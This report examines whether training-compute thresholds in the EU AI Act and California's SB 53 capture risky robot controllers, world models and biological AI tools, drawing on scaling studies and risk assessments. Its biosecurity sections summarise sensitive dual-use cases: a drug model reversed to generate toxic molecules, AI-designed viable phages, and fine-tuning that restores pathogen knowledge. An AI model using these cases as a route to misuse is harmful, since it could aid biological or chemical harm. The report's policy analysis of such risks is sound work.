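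If a company modifying a model neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the original took, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold. That is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP otherwise. Another company that gave a base model without systemic risk as much robot training as GR00T N1 had would probably exceed the lower figure, since its chips would need to average only 19% of their rated speed to do so.

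Crossing the one-third threshold does not make a narrow controller general-purpose. The Commission's rule covers providers of modified general-purpose models, so a company whose robot can only fold laundry could argue that its modified model is no longer general-purpose. If the modified model is still general-purpose, the ordinary duties cover only the modification, such as documenting the new training data. If the base was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified version is one too, which has heavier consequences. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies will become providers by modifying a model only in exceptional circumstances.

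The original developer gets no such relief. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that any further training by the original provider belongs to the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model. So if Gemini Robotics counts as a later stage of Gemini, Google's duties for Gemini cover it, however little robot training Google added. An independent company that applied the same training to the same weights would have no duties as a provider, even if its robots had the same abilities as Google's.

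California's SB 53 also counts later training toward a model's total, but it uses an absolute figure. In AGORA's copy of the text, a person becomes a "frontier developer" only if they use, or intend to use, enough compute to pass 10^26 operations. This most naturally means that the operations must be their own. If a robotics company added 10^24 FLOP to someone else's 2 × 10^26 model, the resulting controller's total would exceed 10^26, but the company's own training would be only 1% of the threshold.

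The two approaches can give opposite results even when the controller remains general. A company that added 4 × 10^24 FLOP to a 10^25 FLOP base model would become a provider in the EU but would be far below California's threshold. If it added 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to a 6 × 10^26 FLOP base model, it would be below the EU's one-third threshold of 2 × 10^26 but above California's threshold. No published robot-training run is close to the second case. The European rule is the main concern for robotics companies today, and only if they train a small base model heavily.

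Product law, rather than a training compute threshold, covers the physical safety of robots. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that this year's amendments also moved the AI requirements for machinery into product law.

### World models that produce video

Developers also train world models, which predict how an environment will change after an action. A robotics company can use one to test a controller without risking a real machine, to generate training data, or to let the robot compare movements before choosing one. Many world models predict video, which takes far more compute to learn than predicting a short list of robot movements.

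Nvidia's Cosmos has the largest published training figure of those considered here. Nvidia reported using a cluster of 10,000 H100 chips over three months for the first Cosmos models, which it released in January 2025. If the chips ran at full speed for 90 days, the total was

10,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP

At 20% to 60% utilisation, it was between 1.5 and 4.6 × 10^25, which is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

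The hardware figure, however, covers a family of models of different sizes and designs. At 40% utilisation, a single model would have needed about a third of the family's compute to pass 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI reviewed Nvidia's releases for its mid-2025 list of models above that level and included only one of them, the language model Nemotron-4 340B. The individual Cosmos models were therefore probably below the threshold, though a regulator that treated the family as one model could conclude the opposite.

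Other world models with usable records are much smaller. The British company Wayve trained GAIA-1, a driving simulator, in three parts, using 64 A100 chips for 15 days, 32 for 15 days and 32 for four days, for a total of at most 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Google DeepMind reported 10.7 billion parameters and 942 billion training tokens for the first version of Genie, which turns a picture into a playable scene. By the usual formula, that is about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC, which predicts the results of a robot's movements, used 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate.

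The table compares these models with both parts of the European Commission's indicative test.

| World model | What it produces | Training FLOP (estimated) | Above 10^23? | Video from text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA-1 (2023) | Driving scenes from video, text and steering actions | At most 4.2 × 10^22 | No | Yes |
| Genie (2024) | Playable scenes from an image | About 6 × 10^22 | No | No |
| Genie 3 (2025) | Interactive scenes from text | – | – | Yes |
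| Cosmos, first family (2025) | Video from text, images or earlier video | At most 7.7 × 10^25 for the family | Yes for the family | Yes for some members |
| V-JEPA 2-AC (2025) | Internal descriptions of future frames | 2.3 × 10^22 | No | No |
| VLA-JEPA (2026) | Internal descriptions of future frames, and robot actions | – | – | No |
| World model inside π0.7 (2026) | Images of the next goal | – | – | Unclear |

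Among these examples, only Cosmos clearly has both text-to-video models and recorded training compute far above 10^23 FLOP. GAIA-1 meets the output condition but used too little compute to meet the threshold. If Wayve trained a similar model with more than twice GAIA-1's maximum compute, that model could meet both conditions and would have to rely on the exception for narrow models.

A robot developer can reuse a large video model's weights or train on data the model generates, and the two methods can give very different compute totals. ByteDance trained GR-2 to generate video from 38 million clips before teaching it robot actions. Because GR-2 keeps the weights from that first stage, its total includes all of the compute used there. Nvidia instead used existing video generators to make data for GR00T N1, and the Commission appears to exclude the compute used to train those generators. A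 controller could therefore be trained on data from a generator that took 10^25 FLOP to train, and its own total would include almost none of that compute.

### World models that predict internal states

V-JEPA 2-AC and VLA-JEPA turn each frame into an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises what the model has detected, and predict the next embedding instead of drawing the next frame. Kadam and Parsa explain that VLA-JEPA therefore does not have to reproduce irrelevant visual detail. A robot reaching for a cup needs to predict where the cup will be, but the pattern of shadows on the table seldom matters.

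A model that produces only embeddings does not meet the European output condition, however much compute its developer uses, because it generates no language, images or video. Yet it can do the same work for a robot as a model that generates video. *Z-sight* (2026) compared a controller that predicts internal states with Fast-WAM, a model that combines world prediction with robot control, on the same humanoid. Both learned from the same demonstrations and received equal amounts of chip time.

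Two robots might be able to do exactly the same tasks even if one plans its movements with a text-to-video model and the other with a model that uses embeddings. If both models were trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, only the text-to-video model would meet the indicative test. The other could still count as general, but only through the Commission's exception for broadly capable models that fail the test.

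Some models fall between these two types. The generators that Nvidia used for GR00T N1 start from an image and follow a written prompt, so a strict reading of "text-to-video" might exclude them. A developer could also remove the text input from a driving simulator, so that it starts from camera footage and takes only steering commands. The simulator would then no longer meet the output condition, but it could predict traffic just as well.

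### Are world models narrow or general?

In April, Kumar and Manning (2025) wrote in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that it was unclear whether OpenAI's video generator Sora would count as general-purpose under the Act. The Commission's guidelines, published three months later, largely settled whether the Act covers video models by including text-to-video models, but they did not discuss world models by name.

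One argument for calling a world model narrow is that it predicts what will happen next in a scene, much as a weather model predicts the next state of the atmosphere. It can't explain a contract or write a program, and a simulator trained only on roads has no obvious use in a kitchen. The Commission's weather example also covers models of "physical systems", which could easily describe a driving simulator. In that example, however, the model can't generate video from text, so a simulator that takes text prompts would not fit it exactly.

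World models may count as general because video can show many different things. A model trained on varied footage can generate video of a factory, a street or an operating theatre from a short description, and developers can adapt it to robots, cars and games. The European Commission accepts that a model with only one type of output, such as video, can be general if that type is flexible enough. GR00T N1 provides some evidence of this flexibility. Nvidia fine-tuned existing video generators on only 3,000 robot recordings, and the generators could then produce plausible footage when given new instructions and unfamiliar objects.

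The evidence of generality is stronger for Cosmos than for GAIA-1. Nvidia trained Cosmos on many kinds of scene and offers it as a base for other companies to adapt, which is close to the Act's description of a general-purpose model. GAIA-1 accepts text and produces video, but the video only shows views from a car. The Commission treats speech transcription as a narrow task without counting each language separately. By the same reasoning, a driving simulator should count as narrow even if it covers many weather conditions and types of junction.

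Embedding models are harder to classify because they may be more general than their output suggests. Meta trained the video encoder behind V-JEPA 2-AC on more than a million hours of internet video before adapting it to robots. Other developers can use the same encoder to classify actions or, once they connect it to a language model, to answer questions about a clip. On its own, the encoder produces only numbers, so the indicative test excludes it, as it does a weather model. If a later version proved as adaptable as a video generator, excluding it would be a false negative under the generality target.

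## Scaling studies: does more compute mean more capability or more danger

Training records show how much compute developers used, but not how much it improved their models. That matters to a regulator considering a separate threshold for one field, such as biology. Heim and Koessler set two conditions for such a threshold. Within the field, risk must increase with training compute, and the developers able to train above the threshold must be few enough for a regulator to oversee.

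The number of developers who can afford to train specialised biological tools is one reason they doubt a compute threshold would suit those tools. Another is that they think factors like data quality matter much more for tools such as AlphaFold 2 than for general models. They find a threshold more plausible for language models trained on biological data, such as ESM3, but in 2024 they could point to only a few studies of how those models improve with compute.

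Researchers have since published more scaling studies, in which they train similar models with different amounts of compute, data or parameters and fit a curve, called a scaling law, to the results. Most of these studies measure prediction error, the gap between a model's output and the right answer on examples not used in training. Such measurements test only the link from compute to error in Heim and Koessler's chain. They don't show whether lower error gives a model useful skill, at the same tasks or new ones, or whether the added skill makes severe harm easier to cause.

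*Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) cites a meta-analysis by Lourie and colleagues in which performance improved predictably with scale on only 39% of 46 practical tasks. On the rest, it rose and fell, got worse or showed no trend.

### Weather models

The most thorough scaling study in weather forecasting is *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, from ETH Zurich. It covers Aurora, AIFS, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and SFNO. The models' original developers had used different variables and error measures, so the researchers retrained many versions of each model under matched conditions. They trained every version on ERA5 records for 1979 to 2020 on a 0.25-degree grid, then tested its six-hour forecasts on the weather of 2021. The experiments took more than 430,000 GPU hours.

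For all five models, the error followed the law

L(D) = α × D^(−β)

where L is the error, D is the amount of data processed in training, and α and β are constants fitted to each model. A larger β means that the error falls faster. It ranged from 0.34 for SFNO to 0.51 for Aurora. Multiplying D by ten multiplies the error by 10^(−β), which for Aurora is

10^(−0.51) ≈ 0.31

Tenfold data therefore cuts Aurora's error by about 69%, or a factor of 3.2. For SFNO the factor is 2.2.

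The study averages squared errors, so a forecaster would notice a smaller improvement than Aurora's factor of 3.2. The square root of 3.2 is about 1.8, so a temperature forecast that had been off by 1.8 degrees would now be off by roughly 1 degree.

"Data" in this law means every example the model processes, including repeats. A developer can increase D tenfold by making ten times as many passes over the same 42 years of weather data, which takes about ten times the compute if the model's size is fixed. The law is therefore good evidence that compute reduces error when the developer spends it on longer training. With a fixed compute budget, processing more data reduced error more than adding parameters did. Pangu-Weather's error showed no clear relationship to total compute, although it fell steadily as the amount of data processed increased.

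Compute predicts capability less well when models differ in design. GraphCast had the lowest error after 30 terabytes of training data, but after 100 terabytes Aurora's error was lower than GraphCast's. The ranking also depends on what is being forecast, since Aurora was best at predicting wind near the ground and GraphCast was best at predicting temperature.

The study also found that GraphCast ran at about 1% of the rated speed of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with 37% for Aurora. If GraphCast's original training on Google's own chips also ran at about 1% of their rated speed, it took about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, far below the range estimated by assuming utilisation typical of language models.

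In weather forecasting, a smaller error almost automatically means more skill, because accurate forecasts are what users want. But however long a developer trains Aurora on these records, its task stays the same: it takes in the state of the atmosphere and predicts a fixed list of quantities a few hours later. By contrast, a language model's training text covers programming, chemistry and law, so reducing its error in predicting the next word can improve its performance in all of them.

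The law also cannot hold indefinitely. It predicts that error would approach zero with enough data, but the atmosphere is chaotic and nobody can forecast it perfectly. The ETH experiments are therefore a poor basis for predicting what a weather model trained with 10^26 FLOP could do, beyond forecasting the weather somewhat better.

### Protein models

Protein language models also make smaller errors with more compute. In *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained more than 300 models with 3.5 million to 10.7 billion parameters. Some predicted each amino acid from those before it, and others filled in hidden amino acids using the sequence on both sides. The error was proportional to C^(−0.027) for the first method and C^(−0.034) for the second, where C is training compute. Ten times the compute therefore lowered the error by 6% to 8%.

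These percentages are not comparable with the weather results, because the two fields measure error on different scales. A more concrete measure is the number of equally likely amino acids the model is, in effect, choosing between. For models that predict the next amino acid, the fitted law puts this number at about 9.4 with 10^21 FLOP and 7.2 with 10^23, compared with 20 for a model that has learned nothing. The 7.2 figure is an extrapolation, since the runs used to fit the law stopped at 10^21 FLOP.

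The improvement also depended on a supply of new sequences. Cheng and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, using the same compute but two datasets. When the tokens came from about 13 passes through a standard set of 15 billion, the model that filled in hidden amino acids overfitted, learning its training sequences so closely that it did worse on new ones. The overfitting disappeared when the researchers added proteins from environmental samples, which brought the supply to 194 billion different tokens.

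*Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (Serrano, Ciudad and Molina, 2024) also found diminishing returns from larger models and a plateau in training error. ProteomeLM, a model that learns from the full set of proteins in an organism, had steadily lower error as it grew from 5.6 million to 112 million parameters. A version with 328 million did no better, which the ProteomeLM paper attributes to having too little data.

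The link from error to skill is less reliable. Biologists often want to know how a mutation, such as swapping one amino acid for another, will affect a protein. A protein language model can estimate this without training on measured mutations. Researchers compare the probabilities it gives the new and natural amino acids, and a much lower probability for the new one suggests that the mutation is harmful.

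Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, compared such estimates with the results of 154 laboratory experiments. Larger models had lower training errors but often made worse estimates:

| Model family | Versions that did better | Versions that did worse |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | 650 million parameters | 3 billion and 15 billion |
| xTrimoPGLM | 3 billion | 10 billion and 100 billion |
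| ProGen3 | 1 billion and 3 billion | 10 billion and 46 billion |

Hou and colleagues attribute the decline to overconfidence. As a model improves at its training task, it gives the natural amino acid a probability closer to 1 and every alternative a probability closer to 0, so almost all mutations look harmful. A very small model has the opposite fault, giving all the amino acids similar probabilities, so almost no mutation looks harmful.

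The protein PTEN shows both faults. In experiments, about 20% of its mutations were harmful. Estimates from an ESM-2 model with 150 million parameters had a correlation of 0.55 with the measured effects on cell growth. The correlation was below 0.3 for both the smallest version, with 8 million parameters, and the largest, with 15 billion. Across many proteins, estimates were best when the model gave the natural amino acids a probability of about 0.3.

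For predicting the effects of mutations, the old US threshold for biological models, 10^23 FLOP, probably singled out the wrong member of the xTrimoPGLM family. The 100-billion-parameter version was above the threshold. The 3-billion-parameter version was better at this task but almost certainly below the threshold, because reaching it would have required training on about 5.6 trillion tokens, more than five times as many as the larger version used.

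In two other comparisons, larger models also did not consistently perform better. *protein lms* (arogozhnikov, 2026) summarises an analysis by Pascal Notin in which performance on this kind of task levelled off above 1 billion parameters and declined above 5 billion. Simple methods that combined a protein's structure with the sequences of its relatives did better than models with billions of parameters. Evo 2, which used the most training compute of the biological models considered earlier, ranked near the bottom. *Fitness Landscape for Antibodies 2* tested whether models could predict the properties that make an antibody usable as a drug. Larger models were no better at predicting binding or clumping, and only marginally better at predicting stability under heat.

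Large protein models still have some advantages. Hou and colleagues note that larger models tend to do better once researchers fine-tune them on measured mutations, because the models no longer have to infer the effects from raw probabilities. Predictions of protein structure have also improved with model size. Cheng and colleagues changed the balance between parameters and data, and report that their two models did better on a range of tasks than established models trained with the same compute.

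More data can also help. *Scaling and Saturation Protein Language Models with Biological Data* compared models trained on yearly versions of a protein database from 2011 to 2024. Predictions of protein function improved overall, though not every year, and had not levelled off. *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets* suggests that the larger ESM-2 models may have gained less than they could have, because their developers added parameters without adding data.

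### Data as the main limit in biology

In 2026, Epoch AI judged that data limits biological models more than compute does. That fits these controlled studies, in which new sequences helped when repeated ones did not. Epoch AI also suggested that compute "might be even less relevant" to abilities that people could misuse, but this is expert opinion, not an experimental result.

If data is the main limit, a biological compute threshold is hard to reconcile with either of Heim and Koessler's conditions. The first condition fails for any dangerous skill that peaks in medium-sized models, as mutation prediction does. Lowering the threshold to include those models conflicts with the second, because so many developers can afford to train them.

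The ESM-2 model with 650 million parameters shows how cheap that can be. Cheng and colleagues report that the developers trained the ESM-2 models on nearly a trillion tokens each, so the usual formula gives at most

6 × 650 × 10^6 × 10^12 = 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP

At Heim and Koessler's optimistic rental price, that much compute costs less than $3,000. A threshold low enough to cover this model would also cover models that any university laboratory could train with a modest grant.

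### Robot controllers

Robots also improve with scale, but most experiments vary the data or the number of parameters instead of total compute. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024), a meta-analysis, found an average exponent of −0.246 for model size across 34 studies. If the metric is an error or failure rate, making a model ten times larger cuts that rate by about 43% (95% confidence interval: 30% to 54%).

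A smaller prediction error does not guarantee that a robot will complete its task. A robot's movements change what it sees next, so one bad grasp can put it in a position that no training recording covered. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that researchers have not yet established a reliable link between prediction error and task success.

The evidence for such a link is unusually strong in one experiment from Nvidia. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, trained versions of a controller on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video of people using their hands. They then fine-tuned each version on the same robot demonstrations of five tasks, such as sorting cards and unscrewing a bottle cap. The error in predicting hand movements followed

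L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

The paper describes D as the number of hours, but D must be in thousands of hours, since the formula would otherwise give a negative error at 20,000 hours. The error fell from 0.024 to about 0.015, and the average score for completing the robot tasks rose from 0.30 to 0.71. This experiment measured both error and skill, but it varied data rather than compute. *Motus2* (2026) found a similar decline in error between 2,000 and 20,000 hours of stereo video, but did not measure robot performance in that test.

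*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) shows that skill can rise while compute stays the same. Its developers trained five versions of a controller on between zero and 7,831 hours of human video, keeping the robot data, design and number of training steps the same. They repeated the video for versions that had less of it. Success on four real tasks rose with each addition of new video. All five versions used roughly the same compute, so no compute threshold could have separated the best from the worst.

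More varied data mainly helps a robot cope with unfamiliar surroundings. In *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), increasing human video from 100 to 50,000 hours left success in familiar simulated scenes almost unchanged, at 87% to 89%, but success in new scenes rose from 49.1% to 73.2%. *Physical AI* describes a study by Lin and colleagues in which four people spent one afternoon recording demonstrations in many places with many objects. Controllers trained on these demonstrations succeeded about 90% of the time on two tasks in new places with new objects.

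Robots that generalise to new scenes do not automatically generalise to new objects. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) trained controllers to handle one object in up to 16 scenes. Success in unseen scenes rose by as much as 36.5 percentage points, but the training did not carry over to unseen objects. Training on eight objects helped with new ones. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) adds that generalising widely and moving precisely are largely separate abilities, so a robot can work in unfamiliar kitchens and still be unable to insert a tight-fitting part.

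Skills can also transfer between machines. Nvidia's video pretraining used a representation of a robot hand with 22 joints. After a little more training on data from a different robot, with shorter arms and three-fingered hands, the controller's success rate on two tasks was more than 30 percentage points higher than without the human video. In another test, a controller learned to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, succeeding 88% of the time. But it had first trained on matched human and robot recordings, and it failed without that stage or the large video collection.

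Measured by generality, these gains are fairly modest. A robot that can fold shirts in more rooms, or with a different hand, is more useful, but it has not gained anything like a language model's range of subjects.

### World models

World models provide the clearest evidence that more compute can bring new physical skills. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained models that, like V-JEPA 2-AC, predict the embeddings of future video frames after a robot moves. The models had 22 million to 8 billion parameters and took between 2 × 10^19 and 9.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, which the researchers calculated by counting every operation in a training step. A scaling law fitted to the models with up to 2 billion parameters accurately predicted the errors of the two larger ones.

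The researchers then used the models to plan a robot arm's movements in simulated kitchens. Skills appeared in a regular order as compute increased.

| Skill | Training compute at which it appeared |
|---|---|
| Moving the gripper to a chosen position | About 10^20 FLOP |
| Doing the same while holding an object | About 3 × 10^20 FLOP |
| Reaching around an obstacle | About 10^21 FLOP, levelling off near 10^22 |
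| Pushing an object towards a target | About 10^22 FLOP |

This experiment measured how compute relates to error and how error relates to skill, and both relationships held in simulation. A regulator could in principle use a robotics threshold of 10^22 FLOP to separate the models in this family that can push an object from those that cannot. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a hundred times the compute of the largest training run here, so it would not distinguish between any of the models in the table.

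A threshold based on this family of models might not work for another family, or even for the same one trained differently. Zholus and colleagues first trained the models to predict only two steps ahead. On the obstacle task, a model with 300 million parameters did better than one with a billion, and compute was only weakly related to success. The orderly pattern emerged after they changed the final stage of training to predict ten steps ahead and used sharper images. The encoder, which turns images into embeddings, also mattered. With the previous version of Meta's encoder, the models did not scale predictably.

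Larger models also did better on a real robot arm. The 8-billion-parameter RoboJEPA model succeeded in 67% of attempts to grasp an object, 50% of attempts to lift one and 27% of attempts to move one to another place. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which used broadly similar training compute, succeeded in 5%, 0% and 53%. The two models had nearly opposite strengths, though the comparison is loose because π0.5 followed written instructions while RoboJEPA received a picture of the goal.

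For world models that generate video, the evidence so far is mostly about error and picture quality. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (Besnier, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained more than 200 driving models with up to 1.1 billion parameters and used the results to predict the error of one with 9 billion. The prediction was 0.0753, 3.6% below the measured 0.0781. The 9-billion-parameter model's videos generally looked more realistic than those of smaller models. But when it was given a path for the car, the path in its videos differed from the real one by 3.84 metres on average, hardly better than the 3.92 metres of a model about an eighth of the size. The study did not test whether either model helped a car drive.

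Unlike in the protein studies, a shortage of new data barely affected these models. Besnier and colleagues cut one model's driving video from 5,500 hours to 55 while keeping the amount of training fixed. The model went through the same clips almost 200 times, yet its error rose by only about 4%. The researchers suspect the repetition did little harm because the training method adds fresh random noise to each clip on every pass. Data may therefore limit protein models more than video models, and a rule that suits one field could be wrong for the other. The best balance between model size and data also varies among driving models. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) found that models that predict the movements of road users should be smaller than language models and train on much more data.

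### From skill to hazard

Heim and Koessler's first condition concerns risk, but none of these experiments measured whether the models became more dangerous. Many are good evidence about how compute relates to error, and some about skill.

A robot's skill alone doesn't show how dangerous it is. In one of the five tasks in Nvidia's robot experiment, the robot had to pick up a syringe, draw liquid from one tube and inject it into another. A robot that does this reliably could use much the same movements to prepare medicines or handle dangerous chemicals. The researchers scored whether the robot completed each step, which is a sensible measure of dexterity but not of hazard. Similarly, a model that predicts the effects of mutations could help a researcher interpret a new variant of a virus or help someone choose harmful mutations to make.

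To test the link between compute and hazard directly, researchers would have to train a family of models with different amounts of compute and assess each on the same dangerous task. They would also have to judge how much each model's help mattered, since a person might be able to do as much with older software, or might still lack the laboratory skills to use the result.

Even a clear trend within one model family might disappear if developers changed the training data. According to Epoch AI, the developers of Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3 left out certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens. If they had replaced some harmless sequences with the same number of tokens from those pathogens, the models might have learned very different things about dangerous organisms, but the formula 6 × N × D would have given the same training compute.

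## Direct assessments of hazard in models below the thresholds

Researchers have mostly assessed the hazards of existing AI models one at a time, without varying training compute. These assessments can still show whether compute thresholds miss dangerous models. Training records show that almost every narrow model falls below the general thresholds, but establishing which of those models could contribute to severe harm is much harder.

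Most of the evidence comes from biology. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* treats how well compute tracks risk there as an open question, and warns that reporting rules based on compute may miss the high-risk tools.

### The Global Risk Index

The broadest assessment is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in September 2025. The researchers searched for tools in eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of a pathogen's properties. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) report a total of 1,107 tools in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, while Zakaria (2026) reports 1,131 in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. The difference hardly matters because the researchers scored only the 57 tools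 they considered state of the art.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated each of 57 tools on its misuse-relevant abilities, maturity and availability, and combined the ratings into a single score. It classified 13 tools as Red (high concern) and 15 as Amber (warranting case-by-case follow-up). The remaining 29, about half, required no immediate action.

Chan and colleagues report that 61.5% of the tools in the dangerous group (8 of 13) were fully open source. Because availability counts toward the score, an open tool can reach the Red band more easily than a closed one with the same abilities. However, the Index found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant abilities and its accessibility, so developers did not seem to be holding back the more dangerous tools.

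Outsiders can't look up the training compute of the 13 Red tools, because the public version of the Index does not name them. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) interprets the omission as a precaution against misuse. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that drew on the private version, names two tools to which the Index gave high priority. One is EVEscape, which predicts mutations that could help a virus evade antibodies. The other is ESM3, whose large version used more than 10^23 FLOP in training but whose open version probably did not.

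The training records still allow a rough count of the Red tools that compute thresholds would have missed. When the Index appeared, only four specialised biological models had published records suggesting that they had reached, or might have reached, 10^23 FLOP: xTrimoPGLM-100B, the large ESM3, Evo 2 and ProGen3. Even if all four were in the Red band, the old American biological threshold of 10^23 would have missed the other nine Red tools. The general thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 would have missed all 13.

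This count assumes that no Red tool had a very large, undisclosed training run and that none uses a frontier language model. The second assumption is less certain because one of the Index's categories covers tools that plan and automate experiments.

A rule that covered every leading biological tool would instead be too broad. Of the 57 tools, 44 fell outside the Red band, so if Red is the right measure of hazard, more than three-quarters of the tools it covered would be false positives.

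But a Red score reflects expert judgement rather than experiment. Zakaria presents the Index as a way to choose which tools deserve deeper assessment, much as Heim and Koessler would use compute to choose which general models to evaluate. RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static and is building an observatory to track and score new tools. The 13 Red tools are therefore probable false negatives, though closer testing might clear some of them.

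### A drug-discovery model and designed viruses

In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues showed how easily a small model could be turned towards harm. They took a generative drug discovery model designed to avoid toxic molecules and reversed that objective. Chan and colleagues report that within hours the model had generated tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, some of them known agents and others new.

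Work on this scale does not require much compute. A server with eight A100 chips running at full speed for ten hours would perform about 9 × 10^19 operations, less than a thousandth of 10^23. A more basic problem for compute thresholds is that changing the model's purpose hardly changed the amount of compute used to develop it, so the harmless and harmful versions would fall on the same side of any threshold.

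The experiment produced a list on a computer, and making a weapon from it would take much more work. A molecule that a model predicts to be toxic may not be, and someone would still have to make it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that evaluators have paid less attention to chemical risks than to biological ones, so there is little later work to compare the result with.

In 2025, King and colleagues used fine-tuned versions of the AI model Evo and its successor, Evo 2, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They based the designs on ΦX174, a phage with only about 5,400 letters of DNA. Sixteen of the designed phages were viable in laboratory tests, and Chan and colleagues describe the phages' sequences as substantially new.

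This result is stronger evidence than an expert's score because it shows that a model far below the general thresholds can help design a working virus. But the phages do not infect people, and the experiment did not test the traits that would make a human virus dangerous.

Chan and colleagues treat predicting a protein's structure, designing a working protein, writing a whole genome, building a viable organism and building a hazardous one as separate achievements. The phage work got as far as building a viable organism. They found no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen and researchers confirmed it in the laboratory.

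The models also have known weaknesses. Sequences from Evo 2 do not adequately reproduce the long-range organisation of natural genomes or the regions that control genes. In another study, Black and colleagues found that Evo 2 could lead to viable phage genomes only within a narrow range around known sequences. This limits how novel its designs are, but not necessarily how dangerous, because a close relative of a known pathogen could also cause harm.

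### Leaving pathogens out of the training data

The developers of Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3 tried to reduce hazard by filtering certain pathogen sequences out of the training data. Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. A compute total does not reflect this filtering.

The exclusion is hard to maintain once anyone can download the weights. Chan and colleagues describe a later study in which researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on data from 110 harmful viruses that infect humans. The model gained a modest ability to identify immune-evading variants of the virus that causes Covid-19. The fine-tuning partly undid the exclusion, but the study did not show that the model could design a dangerous virus.

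Fine-tuning of this kind would barely change the compute total. Even a billion extra letters of DNA would add about one part in 9,300 to Evo 2's training data. That is far too little to trigger the European Commission's one-third rule for modified models, even if Evo 2 counted as general-purpose. To notice the change, a regulator would have to know which data someone had used.

Less is known about how well ESM3's filter works. Epoch AI did not assess how well any of the safeguards in its database work, and it warns that a recorded safeguard is not evidence that nobody can misuse the model.

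### How many developers check for danger

Of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's 2026 biology database, only 3.2% have any documented safeguard, such as limits on who can use the model, blocks on harmful outputs, or filtering of the training data. Only 2.5% have a documented risk assessment from before their release, and 2.3% have a reported test of whether they could perform a risky task.

The figures for specialised models are lower still, because the database also contains frontier language models, which raise the overall figures. Among frontier language models, 95% have safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other models. About 30 of the 1,196 models (2.5%) have a documented risk assessment, and 60% of those are frontier language models. That leaves only about a dozen specialised biological models with an assessment, including Evo 2.

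This pattern is roughly what one would expect if models trained with more compute get more attention. Frontier developers face legal duties and public pressure to test their models, while a university group releasing a protein model usually faces neither. In an earlier count of more than 360 biological models, Villalobos and Atanasov also found safeguards on fewer than 3%, although the most capable models tended to have more.

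However, these rates do not show how many hazardous models lack safeguards, because Epoch AI did not separate dangerous models from harmless ones. A model that sorts enzymes into families, for example, may not need a safeguard. The count may also miss some safeguards. Epoch AI used a language model to extract most of the data, then checked by hand every entry that reported a safeguard. This check removes false reports but does not find safeguards that the language model missed.

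The low rates matter most for the tools the Index placed in the Red band. If eight of those are fully open source, anyone can copy and modify them, and their developers cannot recall them. Zakaria makes this point about open biological tools in general. A compute threshold would not have prompted a review before release, when a review could still have kept the weights private.

### From a design to real harm

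Some reviewers doubt that current biological models are very dangerous. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a consensus report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, finds that current models have limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease. A model can estimate a single property, such as whether a mutation helps a virus avoid an antibody, but virulence and transmission depend on many interacting molecules and on the host. Researchers don't have enough good data on these traits to train a reliable model.

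The National Academies' report came out in the spring of 2025, before the phage experiment, but the experiment does not contradict it, because ΦX174 has one of the simplest genomes known and a phage only has to infect a bacterium in a dish. If data limit the models, however, publishing a better dataset could increase the hazard without any increase in compute. The report's conclusion would then be reassuring about today's models, but compute would not reliably warn of more dangerous ones.

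Someone with a harmful design still needs laboratory skill to make it. Chan and colleagues review several studies of how much AI helps people with this. In a randomised trial with 153 participants, access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks related to virology, though novices with access made modestly more progress on intermediate steps. A trial of that size could miss a small effect. Two earlier studies, one by OpenAI and one by RAND, also found that language models gave no statistically significant advantage over the internet alone.

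AI helps much more with work on a computer than with physical work. A 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based tasks found that novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The gap between digital and physical work matters for judging narrow models because almost everything a protein or genome model does is digital. Such a model could make design much easier while leaving laboratory work nearly as hard as before.

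All these trials tested general chatbots, so they bear only indirectly on biological tools. They measure an obstacle to producing any design, but not how much a better design would help someone who already has the laboratory skills. A trained virologist might gain little from a chatbot's explanations but a lot from a model that ranks mutations. Testing that directly would be expensive and legally difficult, and could be dangerous.

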